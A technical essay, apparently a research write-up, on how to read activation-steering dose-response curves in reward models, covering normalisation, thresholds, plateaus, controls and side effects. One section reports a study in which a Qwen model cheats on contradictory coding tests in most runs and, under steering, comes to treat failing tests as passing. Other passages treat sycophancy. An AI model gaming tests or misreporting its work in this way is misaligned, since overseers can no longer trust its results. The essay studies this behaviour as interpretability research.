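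Nadaf's tests with edited texts suggest that something else did differ. The confidence direction raised Skywork's reward, but Skywork scored the authoritative version lower than the hedged one in both confidence test pairs. The small tests for length and sycophancy conflicted with the verbosity and agreement directions in the same way. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery, which is plausible but would not explain the length and confidence results.

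### A shared "better response" component

The confidence and hedging directions may both raise Skywork's reward because they share a component for better responses in general. Suppose that they would be exact opposites without this component, and that it contributes equally to both slopes. Then

shared contribution = (0.766 + 0.711) / 2 = 0.74

contribution of confidence itself = (0.766 − 0.711) / 2 = 0.03

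On these assumptions, about 96% of the confidence slope is unrelated to confidence. In ArmoRM, both slopes are 0.0063, so confidence makes no measurable contribution.

The assumptions are crude, but Nadaf's other results make a shared component plausible. In Skywork, the directions for four dimensions of quality had pairwise cosines between 0.534 and 0.917. Calculating the cosines among the six concept directions would be a quick further check. A strongly negative cosine between confidence and hedging would limit the size of the shared component, while a positive one would support the explanation.

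### Random directions are too easy to beat

Skywork's activations have 4,096 entries, so the cosine between the reward direction and a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The agreement direction's cosine of 0.340 is 22 times the standard deviation, and even hedging's is 16 times. All six concepts pass this test easily, but so would many directions that researchers could derive from real text without any concept in mind.

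Random directions are nearly at right angles to everything, including whatever distinguishes good writing from bad, but real activations are less so. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the alignment between ordinary activations and the gradient of the next-token prediction in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. The average absolute cosine was 0.033, compared with 0.018 for random vectors.

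*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes the difference between two real activations as a harder baseline. In a reward model, a researcher could subtract the final activation of one ordinary response from that of another. Steering along this difference at the reward head changes the reward with a slope proportional to the gap between the two responses' rewards. Any two responses with different scores therefore yield a direction that "drives reward". A concept direction needs a larger slope than directions from such arbitrary pairs.

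Beating random directions does not show that a steering direction is the right one, or even close to it. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, setting the doses so that every direction changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The tested direction raised the outcome by 4.23, while 320 random directions raised it by 1.12 on average and none matched the tested one. But directions with a cosine of only about 0.30 to the tested one raised it by 3.07 on average, more than at least 95% of the random directions did.

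A random draw is as likely to produce v as −v, so purely linear effects would average out to about zero. The average rise of 1.12 must therefore come from the part of the effect that v and −v share. Steering in the opposite of the tested direction changed the outcome by −3.90, so the part of its effect that flips with the sign was 4.07 and the shared part was only 0.17. The tested direction's effect therefore differed from that of a generic disturbance.

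Luo and colleagues also built controls from the same examples as the tested direction, after randomly reversing some of the pairs. Four of these 320 controls had a larger effect than the tested direction, but their cosines with it were between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were nearly copies. About a quarter of all the controls had cosines above 0.5. This kind of control can be too strict a test because it retains much of the tested direction. Researchers should therefore report how closely their controls align with the tested direction, along with how many had a smaller effect.

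### Reward models that are linear by design

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, in which a rising line is guaranteed for every feature with a positive weight. They cut a language model off at its middle layer, passed the last token's activation through an SAE encoder, and calculated the reward as

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

One of its features, which GPT-4o labelled as technical or analytical content such as calculations and programming, has a weight of 0.000801. Raising the feature's activation by 10 adds exactly 0.00801 to the reward of any text, so a steering curve would only recover the weight.

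Adding the feature's direction before the encoder has a less predictable effect. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the SAE has 65,536 features and keeps only the 192 largest activations, so a feature that enters this group displaces another. But we don't need a sweep to establish that an active feature with a positive weight contributes to SARM's reward. It is still uncertain whether the label accurately describes the feature.

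### What makes a rise informative

A rise is more informative when the researcher injects the vector early enough for later layers to process it. Suppose a direction at a middle layer of Skywork has a cosine of 0.05 with the reward direction. If the vector just passed along the residual stream to the head, the ratio of 2.90 would imply a slope of about 0.15. A measured slope of 0.6 would mean that later layers' responses to the vector produced most of the effect. Later layers can also respond to irrelevant directions, so the researcher needs to make the same comparison for the controls.

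Late injection can also affect how a network expresses an answer rather than the judgement behind it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then changed the key so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, but kept the same vectors. Steering still favoured the letters from the old key, with an effect of 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while the effect on the intended meanings was −0.33. Under the original key, both effects had been 4.63, so the original test could not distinguish them.

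With vectors matched for length, Gao and colleagues found this mainly in later layers. A component with 15.4% of the vectors' squared length retained 96.3% of the effect on the letters. At Skywork's reward head, the corresponding share for the agreement direction is 11.6% (0.340²). The other 88.4% is at right angles to the reward direction and cannot directly change the score. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, where Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers, the effect followed the meanings rather than the letters.

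The slope also has to differ clearly from the slopes of suitable controls. Suppose a researcher expects a feature to have a slope of 0.9, give or take 0.2, and measures 0.85. If the control slopes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the result is about 80 times as likely under the researcher's theory as under the control distribution, assuming both distributions are normal. If the controls instead have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio is only 1.3. The ratio of 80 also depends on the far tail of the control distribution, and 20 or 30 control directions are too few to estimate that tail reliably.

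Opposite effects from steering with +v and −v are weaker evidence than they appear. When the curve is straight, a rise for +v guarantees a fall for −v, whatever v represents. The check is more useful when the researcher also predicts opposite effects for different features.

Zeng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama-3.2-1B. They used Anthropic's public preference dataset to identify SAE features associated with helpful responses and others associated with harmful ones. They amplified or suppressed each kind and asked GPT-4o whether the steered response was better than the original. Amplifying helpful features and suppressing harmful ones should give win rates above 50%, and the other two interventions should give rates below 50%.

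| Intervention | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK | Gated | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful features amplified | 62.5% | 46% | 26% | 44% | 38% |
| Harmful features suppressed | 62.9% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Helpful features suppressed | 35.0% | 50% | 34% | 38% | 50% |
| Harmful features amplified | 35.7% | 36% | 50% | 52% | 38% |

Only ScopeSAE, which Zeng and colleagues designed, shows the expected pattern. For the other four SAE types, 15 of the 16 win rates are at or below 50%, as expected if steering usually made responses worse. A researcher who only suppressed helpful features would have seen the expected decline with TopK (34%) and Gated (38%), about as large as with ScopeSAE (35%). But those two SAEs fail the other tests because amplifying their helpful features also made responses worse.

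ScopeSAE's individual margins are modest. If each condition had 50 comparisons, each margin would be about two standard errors from 50%, although four such results in the predicted directions would be much harder to explain by chance. In a reward model at small doses, the same design contains only two independent tests, because suppressing a feature reverses the effect of amplifying it. An arbitrary pair of features would then produce all four predicted directions one time in four.

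Correctly predicting the size of the effect in advance can provide stronger evidence, depending on where the prediction comes from. A gradient gives the slope for any direction, relevant or not, so a match mainly confirms that the code works. A prediction from natural text is more likely to fail, so a match is stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relationship between each feature and the model's output on ordinary prompts, then compared its slope with the local effect of steering. The median steering effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the fitted slope, depending on the model.

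In their example, two internal quantities are always equal on natural text, but the output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, yet steering it alone does not change the output.

A better prediction starts from the claim about the property. Suppose a researcher rewrites 100 answers to make them more polite, which raises the politeness feature by 1.5 standard deviations and the reward by 0.6 points. If the feature accounts for the whole effect, steering should raise the reward by about 0.4 points per standard deviation. Before the sweep, the researcher records a predicted slope of 0.3 to 0.5. If the slopes of control directions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only 10% of them would fall in this range, so a successful prediction would have a likelihood ratio of up to 10. A slope of 1.5 would count against the claim that the feature accounts for the whole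 effect of politeness, even though the curve would be steeper.

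## What thresholds, plateaus and reversals show

Most dose-response curves bend if the sweep goes far enough. The network's arithmetic and the choice of outcome measure can produce a flat start, a flat top or a fall, whatever the feature represents. So a flat start doesn't by itself show that the feature needs a minimum dose, a flat top doesn't show that it has saturated, and a fall doesn't show that the earlier rise was spurious.

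### How normalisation bends a curve

The straight-line prediction for Skywork treats the final normalisation as division by a fixed number, but a large enough dose changes that number. Suppose a researcher steers just before the last normalisation layer, where a text's activation h has length n. The vector v has length one and is at right angles to h, so the steered activation has length √(n² + α²). In Llama-based reward models such as Skywork, the normalisation then rescales the activation to a standard length. With t = α/n as the dose in activation lengths, the reward is

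r = K(a + ct) / √(1 + t²)

Here a is the cosine between h and the reward direction, c is the cosine between v and the reward direction, and K is a constant for the model. The formula leaves out the head's constant b and treats the normalisation's own fixed weights as part of the reward direction. The slope of the curve is

dr/dt = K(c − at) / (1 + t²)^(3/2)

The slope at zero dose is Kc for every text. If a and c are both positive, the reward peaks at t = c/a and then falls. If a is negative and c is positive, the reward rises at every positive dose but levels off. The table uses K = 20 and c = 0.1.

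| Dose t | Reward, a = 0.2 | Reward, a = −0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 4.37 | −3.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 4.47 | −2.68 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 4.24 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3.58 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 1.18 | 1.96 |
| Very large | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The same feature can show either a reversal or a plateau, depending on the text. A researcher would find a reversal by testing only high-scoring answers and a plateau by testing only low-scoring ones. Neither shape proves or refutes that the feature has a causal role.

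At very large doses the added vector outweighs the text, and every text gets the score of the vector alone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that a language model's next-token scores likewise converge, as steering strength grows, on values that depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt. In their experiments, the models' prediction error on a million tokens of web text levelled off at large doses in both directions. The peaks in token probability in their simplified model come instead from competition between tokens, which does not arise at a reward head. The peak dose varies with the prompt, and words unrelated to the target concept peak at lower doses than related ones.

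Averaging the two texts gives a smooth saturating curve that neither text follows. The curve reaches half its maximum at t = 1/√3, or about 0.58, whatever the value of c. If normalisation causes a plateau and the values of a average zero, every feature has the same EC50 in activation lengths, but the EC50s would differ when measured in standard deviations. If the activation length is 200, a feature with a standard deviation of 8 would have an EC50 of 14 standard deviations, and one with a standard deviation of 1 would have an EC50 of 115. The second feature would look much less potent only because it varies less on ordinary text.

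Normalisation matters little at ordinary doses. With that activation length and a standard deviation of 8, the peak at t = 0.5 is at a dose of 12.5 standard deviations. A feature with c = 0.02 would peak at only 2.5 standard deviations on the high-scoring text, but it would raise the reward there by 0.02 points.

### Where thresholds come from

**Gating inside the network.** Many units in a network output zero until their input passes a certain level, so a small dose may have little effect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer of six language models towards a chosen direction, without changing their length, and measured how far the activation near the end of the network moved. It moved little under small rotations and much more under larger ones. The effect still rises slightly at small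 doses, so this result is compatible with the nearly exact straight lines that Guo and colleagues found at very small doses.

Steering along a wealth direction or a gender direction left the flat stretch at a smaller dose than steering along an even mixture of the two. If the two directions are equally sensitive, the fitted curve implies that the mixture needs a dose about 6% larger. Mixing random directions did not increase the dose needed. Random directions also had weaker effects than the feature directions, so a random control may still be on its flat stretch at a dose where a real feature has left it. A gap between a feature and random controls could then reflect the network's sensitivity to features in general, which is another reason to include directions from irrelevant contrasts as controls.

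A threshold in the output need not come from a single switch. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space within which the output hardly changes, with boundaries that sharpen as models get larger or train for longer. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off. The flat stretches are more pronounced when there are more layers between the intervention and the measurement. A researcher can therefore check for gating by injecting the same feature at a later layer, which should weaken the threshold.

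A discontinuous outcome measure can also create a threshold. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) asks whether a language model's explanation of an answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. One measure is the next-token distribution at a chosen position, which registers very small shifts. The other is the explanation the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. If steering never changes which token is most probable, the explanation stays identical and the measured effect is exactly zero.

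Suppose the leading token's raw score is 1.0 above the next token's, and each unit of dose reduces that lead by 0.4. The probabilities change immediately, but the text does not change until the dose passes 2.5. A reward model's choice between two responses has a similar threshold, even though the rewards themselves are continuous. A response that leads by 1.8 points and loses 0.5 per standard deviation of dose stays ahead until the dose reaches 3.6 standard deviations. Plotting the margin instead of the choice avoids this artificial threshold. Eftekharizadeh also rules out raising the strength until the text changes, because that would be searching for a positive result.

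Researchers can also mistake a cut-off they chose for a threshold in the network. *Look Before You Steer* records the smallest tested coefficient at which each SAE feature raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In one condition with 100 features, 23 needed a coefficient of 2, 39 needed 3 and 25 needed 5, while 12 never reached the target. These figures rank the features by how much steering they need, but they do not show that anything switches on at those doses. A refusal rate that rose steadily by 4 points per unit would also reach the target, at a coefficient of 2.5.

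In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to explain topics while steering them with unrelated SAE features. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered runs, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. No restarts occurred in 7,892 unsteered runs.

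Successful recoveries were most common slightly below the dose at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. At higher doses the text became repetitive and recoveries were rarer. Such resistance could keep an outcome near normal at moderate doses and then fail at higher ones, which would look like a threshold. But at 3.8%, it is too rare here to change the shape of a curve much. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of runs, and a similar ablation could test whether resistance causes a threshold elsewhere.

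A reward model writes no text, so it cannot restart an answer. Much of the self-correction also seems to be a reaction to text already written, because an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of runs. Later layers of a reward model could still offset an added vector, but these experiments counted only verbal corrections and did not measure such an effect.

### Sharp thresholds behind a smooth curve

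Averaging can hide sharp thresholds, as in the earlier example, where 2-point jumps averaged out to a straight line. Suppose instead that the doses at which prompts jump are normally distributed around 1.5. The table gives the average change in reward for standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Dose | Average change, narrow spread | Average change, wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
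| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.95 | 1.68 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The steepness of the average curve depends only on how much the prompts differ, so the steepness estimated by fitting a Hill function to it would be unrelated to the mechanism.

The same thing happens in human populations. Even if each person has a fixed fatal dose of a poison, the death rate rises smoothly with the dose because the fatal dose differs between people. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues draw a similar comparison with students who become more likely to cheat as an exam goes worse, but who start from different baselines. In their runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 73% of the transcripts without cheating at some point reached the level of "task badness" at which other transcripts cheated.

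Some of the variation between prompts may come from their starting points. If a gate opens when a feature reaches 2.0, a prompt that starts at 0.2 needs a dose of 1.8, and one that starts at 0.8 needs only 1.2. Plotting reward against the level reached, instead of the dose added, would line up these jumps in reward and make the average curve steeper. If the curve doesn't get steeper, the researcher can look at individual prompts' curves to see whether they respond gradually or have thresholds that differ for other reasons.

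### Telling plateaus apart

Three common causes of a plateau make different predictions about what happens when the researcher changes the experiment.

| Cause | Why the curve flattens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The added vector lengthens the activation, and rescaling shrinks everything in it | Hold the rescaling at its unsteered value and see whether the curve straightens |
| Redundancy | Another feature already supplies the same signal | Suppress the other feature, then steer again |
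| Bounded outcome | The measure cannot go much higher or lower | Use an unbounded measure, or start from texts with more room to change |

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives an example of normalisation limiting a steering vector. Steering vectors trained for the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse at two layers than at neighbouring ones. Inserting the vector just after the next layer's input normalisation, instead of before it, largely restored performance.

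Replotting the curve against the cosine between the steered activation and the feature also tests for normalisation. If the original activation is at right angles to the feature, a dose of t activation lengths gives a cosine of t / √(1 + t²), so doses of 0.5, 1 and 2 give 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. Doubling the dose from 1 to 2 therefore changes the angle much less than the length. At the reward head, if the values of a average zero, a plateau caused by normalisation becomes a straight line on this scale.

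*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) supports measuring angle and length separately. In seven language models, probes given only an activation's direction detected sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about as well as probes given the whole activation. Probes given only its length did little better than chance. But length still affected output quality. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activation by up to 20% reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the intended effect.

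Redundancy is harder to detect because it involves features that the researcher is not steering. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for courtesy when either of two features is active. Raising one of them does not change the reward for a text where the other is already active.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report a likely case in Qwen3-1.7B. They suppressed three features associated with philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at the same coefficient reduced the instructions to bare sentence structures full of placeholder words. The joint vector was nearly twice as long as a single one, but its size probably doesn't explain the effect. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced placeholders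 in 6 of 2,400 completions, compared with 7 of 72 under joint suppression.

A bounded outcome is the easiest cause of a plateau to check. If steering raises a reward margin from 2 to 4 to 6 points, the predicted preference rises from 88% to 98% to 99.8%. The preference nearly levels off, but the margin keeps rising at the same rate. If a plateau remains after all three tests, it is more plausible that the model limits how much it rewards the feature.

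### A steady fall with a changing cause

A dose-response curve can keep rising or falling after the reason for the change has shifted. This happened when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted their task badness direction from Qwen3.6-27B's activations on a coding problem with contradictory tests. They had built the direction from 1,774 short stories about 50 tasks. The models that wrote the stories were told not to mention feelings or summarise how the task was going, and none of the stories involved cheating on tests.

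The table lists the cheating rates given earlier along with their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. The last column shows what share of replies after a failed test pointed out the contradiction, counting only runs without cheating.

| Dose, in activation lengths | Runs with cheating | Log-odds | Replies that noticed the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3.5 | – |
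| −0.125 | 83% | 1.6 | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | −0.4 | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | −2.2 | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | – | 10% |

In percentages, the curve falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In log-odds, it is nearly linear as far as −0.375, and each step lowers the log-odds by 1.75 to 2.03. Most of the S-shape therefore comes from percentages being bounded at 0 and 100.

The model's behaviour changed at −0.25, although neither curve bends there. It still identified the tests as contradictory, and it kept trying honest repairs for longer. In runs where it cheated, it first did so at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. At stronger doses it had less reason to cheat, but only because it increasingly treated failing tests as passing.

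Scores on general ability tests were a much weaker warning sign. At −0.5, they fell by 5.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The model also solved an ordinary version of the coding problem in all 20 attempts, because believing that the tests pass does no harm when they really do. At +0.375, 4% to 13% of requests exceeded the time limit, and at +0.5 about 20% did. The researchers therefore treated 0.25 in either direction as the most steering they could apply without impairing the model.

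The unsteered cheating rate on the first problem was already 97%, which left no room to test whether adding the direction increases cheating. On a second problem, the unsteered rate was 41%, and doses of +0.125 and +0.25 raised it to 75% and 87%. The log-odds rose by 1.5 and then by 0.8, so the second increase was not smaller just because the rate was nearing 100%.

The comparison directions support a fairly specific effect in Qwen. Steering at −0.25 with a desperation direction lowered cheating on the first problem to 64%, compared with 80% for a task-impossibility direction and 83% for a nostalgia direction. A random direction left it unchanged. The evidence is weaker in GPT-OSS-20B. Subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions lowered it further, to 1 run in 146, apparently by making the model reason for longer and solve more problems honestly.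 Adding task badness did not increase cheating in that model either, although the rate could have risen much further.

Even the moderate doses in Qwen were far outside ordinary variation. Before a cheat, task badness typically rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, an increase of roughly a tenth of the 0.25 dose. If the log-odds of cheating remain linear in dose for changes this small, that increase would raise a 41% cheating rate to about 50%. The natural effect could therefore be worth attention but much smaller than the effects seen on the steering curve.

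The steering grids of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen include real reversals, with two explanations. Subtracting one Gemma feature, labelled as a disclaimer about being an AI, reduced disclaimers because the model switched coherently to speaking as "we", which they call a mode switch. A Qwen feature produced a similar rise and fall only because the output broke down. Common checks for loops and abnormal length detected no degeneration in some conditions where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. When a curve falls, experimenters should therefore use a more sensitive test than these to check whether the model still works.

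### Activations that ordinary text never produces

Both thresholds and steady rises can come from parts of a network that ordinary inputs never use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) build a small network that gives positive scores to inputs of type A and zero to inputs of type B. They subtract the average B activation from the average A activation and add the resulting vector to the activation of each of two B inputs. Both scores become positive, which seems to confirm that the vector carries the A property.

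Multiplying their vector by a dose k turns the example into two dose-response curves. For k between 0 and 1, they are

score of first B input = max(0, 1.5k − 1)

score of second B input = 0.25k

The first input does not respond until k = 2/3, when a unit that is inactive on every natural input turns on. The second responds immediately, through a unit that some natural A inputs also activate. At k = 1, the natural difference between the averages, the artificial route gives a score of 0.5 and the natural route gives 0.25. The threshold and the larger effect therefore both come from a mechanism that the network never uses without steering.

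After steering, one entry of the first activation is −0.5, while natural inputs only ever produce 0 or 1 there. When Grant and colleagues move the activation back among combinations of natural A activations, its score returns to zero. A dose of ordinary size can therefore produce an abnormal activation, because it changes several entries together in a way that no input does.

Leaving the natural distribution is not always a problem. A change that has no effect on later layers doesn't undermine a claim about the output, and an injection claim may be intended to cover abnormal activations. But for a claim about how the model treats a property in text, a response through a silent unit is misleading. Grant and colleagues also give an example in which the same steered activation has no apparent side effect in one context but changes the network's answer in another. They recommend reporting how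 far an intervention moves activations from natural ones and repeating it in different contexts. With an SAE, a researcher can also list the features that become active under steering but never on ordinary text.

### Where to end the range

Stopping the sweep when the reward begins to fall always produces a rising curve, and continuing until it falls often produces a reversal. The sweep's limit therefore has to depend on something other than the reward.

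Studies of language models deal with degraded output at high doses in several ways. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) plots every dose but joins the points with a line only where a separate score for fluency and format is above 4.0. *Look Before You Steer* removes outputs that are shorter than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row or are extremely improbable, which excluded about 24% of outputs at one layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest staying below the dose at which the output clearly degenerates or stops depending on the prompt. Pinto sets the limit by comparing the tested direction with random ones, but this limit is less independent because it uses the behaviour under study.

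A reward model produces no text whose fluency anyone could check, but it can rank responses. Before the sweep, a researcher can choose several hundred preference pairs unrelated to the feature and steer both responses in each pair. A reasonable limit is the largest dose at which, with either sign, all of the following hold:

- The feature stays within its natural range on at least 95% of texts.
- The average size of the margin on unrelated pairs is at least 90% of its unsteered value.
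- Accuracy on those pairs is no more than 2 percentage points below its unsteered value.

The exact percentages are a matter of judgement, but the researcher has to fix them before looking at the curve. Accuracy alone is not enough because, for activations of equal length, normalisation at the reward head divides every margin by √(1 + t²) without changing the order of any pair. The margin condition detects this shrinkage at t = 0.48, just before the peak in the first example.

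The tested feature and its controls should share the smallest dose limit that applies to any of them, so that the comparison covers the same doses. The researcher can plot results beyond that limit as separate points but should leave them out of the fit.

This rule may exclude real effects. For example, a feature for general quality might properly change margins on all kinds of pairs. The injection claim can then still extend beyond the limit, but a claim about the property would need support from edited texts. The rule can also miss narrow damage, just as the ordinary coding problem missed it for Qwen, so some of the unrelated pairs should depend on abilities that the steering might impair. For an agreement feature, these could be pairs in which only one response corrects a factual error that the user did not make.

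Suppose a feature is normally distributed and its largest natural value is 4 standard deviations above average. The natural-range condition then limits steering to about 2.4 standard deviations, while the margin condition, with the late-layer values used earlier, would allow about 12. The sweep is interpretable only up to the lower limit, so a plateau at 8 standard deviations is not evidence about how the reward model uses the feature on ordinary text.

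## Off-target effects and specificity

A dose within these limits can still change much more than the reward. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as concision or taking the initiative, and had another model rate the answers for 67 behaviours. On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others, depending on the model. If steering a reward model has similar side effects, some could cause a rise in reward that a researcher credits to the feature.

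### Why specificity is more useful in steering

Critics of specificity often cite smoking, a single cause with many effects. *Specificity of association in epidemiology* (Blanchard, 2022) describes how some epidemiologists in the 1950s refused to blame smoking for lung cancer because smokers also had higher rates of heart disease and other cancers. They were wrong to demand specificity, which Hill himself warned against.

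Noel Weiss helped revive the idea in *Can the “Specificity” of an Association be Rehabilitated* (2002), using examples such as cycle helmets and head injuries. Blanchard finds such examples convincing but thinks they don't explain why specificity is good evidence in general. His explanation is that when epidemiologists study diet, work or pollution, the usual rival explanation is a social factor such as poverty, which raises the risk of many diseases. If an exposure is associated with only one or two diseases, poverty is a poor explanation for the link. This reasoning still applies if the exposure has several effects, as long as poverty would produce more.

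The same reasoning applies to steering, because a vector that damages the model, or makes any response look better, should change many scores at once. This partly answers Höfler's worry that specificity helps only in simple, well-understood systems. Nobody fully understands a reward model, but a researcher only needs to know that these rival explanations would have broad effects.

One way to do this is to use a falsification outcome, also called a negative control. Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) described how to use such controls in epidemiology. Blanchard's example is hormone replacement therapy. Women who took it had less heart disease, but they also had a lower risk of violent death, which hormones cannot prevent. Their social position probably explains the difference in violent deaths and may explain the one in heart disease too.

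Experiments need such controls as well, even though random assignment removes confounding. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) discusses a trial in which researchers sent children educational text messages during school closures. The messages might improve numeracy by teaching something or by making children try harder. The researchers therefore included a question that mainly required effort and found no substantial change in the answers. A steering vector that is a compound treatment raises the same problem.

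### Four kinds of off-target effect

Some side effects weaken the claim that a feature drives reward, while others only make the feature a poor way to adjust the reward without changing anything else.

| Off-target effect | Does it count against the causal claim? | Does it count against the feature as a control knob? |
|---|---|---|
| Other features change | Only if one of them offers a rival explanation for the rise in reward | Only if they affect scores that matter |
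| The model scores other qualities differently | Only if the claim implies that it should not | Yes |
| General competence falls | Yes, at the doses where this happens | Yes |
| All rewards shift equally | Not against an injection claim, but it does not support a claim about preferences | Usually not |

Steering almost inevitably changes some later features, because later layers process the added vector. Suppose a verbosity vector also raises a thoroughness feature, and the reward slope falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the researcher holds thoroughness at its unsteered value. Most of the vector's effect on reward then depends on the change in thoroughness. This is compatible with the claim that verbosity drives reward if the model computes thoroughness partly from verbosity, but not if the vector itself was a mixture of the two.

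A researcher can check other qualities with pairs of responses that differ in only one respect, such as a correct and an incorrect answer of equal length. Suppose steering towards politeness reduces the correct answer's lead from 3.0 points to 2.4. Politeness may still drive the reward, and the model may penalize errors less in polite answers. But using this vector to adjust rewards during training would weaken the chatbot's incentive to be correct. The same risk applies to SteerRM, which switches off formatting features.

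A loss of general competence is more serious for the causal claim, because a damaged model can produce the expected effect by accident. Suppose subtracting an agreement feature lowers the model's preference for flattering answers from 2.0 points to 1.4. General damage would explain the whole drop if margins on unrelated pairs also shrink by 30%, but only about 0.1 of the 0.6 points if they shrink by 5%. Damage makes the result at that dose very weak evidence for the claim, though it does not refute it.

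A uniform shift in reward cancels out when the researcher compares responses that received the same dose. It matters only if the researcher steers some responses and not others, or accepts responses above a fixed reward threshold.

### Predicting which features have side effects

Changes in other features are easy to count. In June 2026, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether a researcher could predict them without steering. Duan took 300 SAE features from each of four language models, added each feature's direction at the last token with a coefficient of 1, and measured two things:

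stability = average over texts of |cosine between the change in output on that text and the average change|

collateral = average number of later features that change by more than 0.05 / average size of the change in output

A feature with high stability has a similar effect on every text. A feature with low collateral disturbs few other features relative to the size of its effect.

Duan then tried to predict side effects from properties of each feature that can be measured without steering. These included how close its direction is to those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and its direct effect on next-token scores. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of later features disturbed was 0.56 in GPT-2-small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

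These correlations are strong enough to be useful, so Duan used the predictions to choose new features and steered them on new texts. The table compares features predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538* | 3.49 | 4.01* |
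| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803* | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281* |

The clean features did better on both measures only in GPT-2, and the collateral result there was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, the clean features had about a quarter less collateral but were hardly more stable. The best single predictor also varied between models, so a researcher would have to refit the predictions for each reward model. The predictions could help choose features for a sweep, but they are too imprecise to replace measuring side effects.

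The low stability in Llama shows that an average effect can be a poor guide to the effect on individual texts. A cosine of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, so the effect on a typical text pointed in a very different direction from the average effect. A reward is a single number, so its change on a text can only have the same sign as the average change or the opposite sign. Stability, computed without the absolute value, is then the share of texts that match the average's sign minus the share that don't. If steering raises the reward on 80% of texts and lowers it on 20%, stability is 0.6. A researcher can report this figure next to the slope without extra experiments.

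### Influence without specificity

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite answers to be more and more sycophantic, then kept the SAE features whose average activation never fell from one level to the next. They say that steering only these features avoids off-target effects. The filter should remove some irrelevant features, probably including any that tracked only answer length, which did not rise steadily across the rewrites. But a feature for agreement in general could easily pass, and steering against it might make a model reject true statements along with false ones.

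Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found this problem with a direction built by a standard method. The direction was Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average activation before it disagreed with a user minus its average activation before it agreed. Buchan tested it on pairs of conversations in which the user took opposite sides of a topic. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just going along with the user, while one that agrees only that the Earth is round has a stable view.

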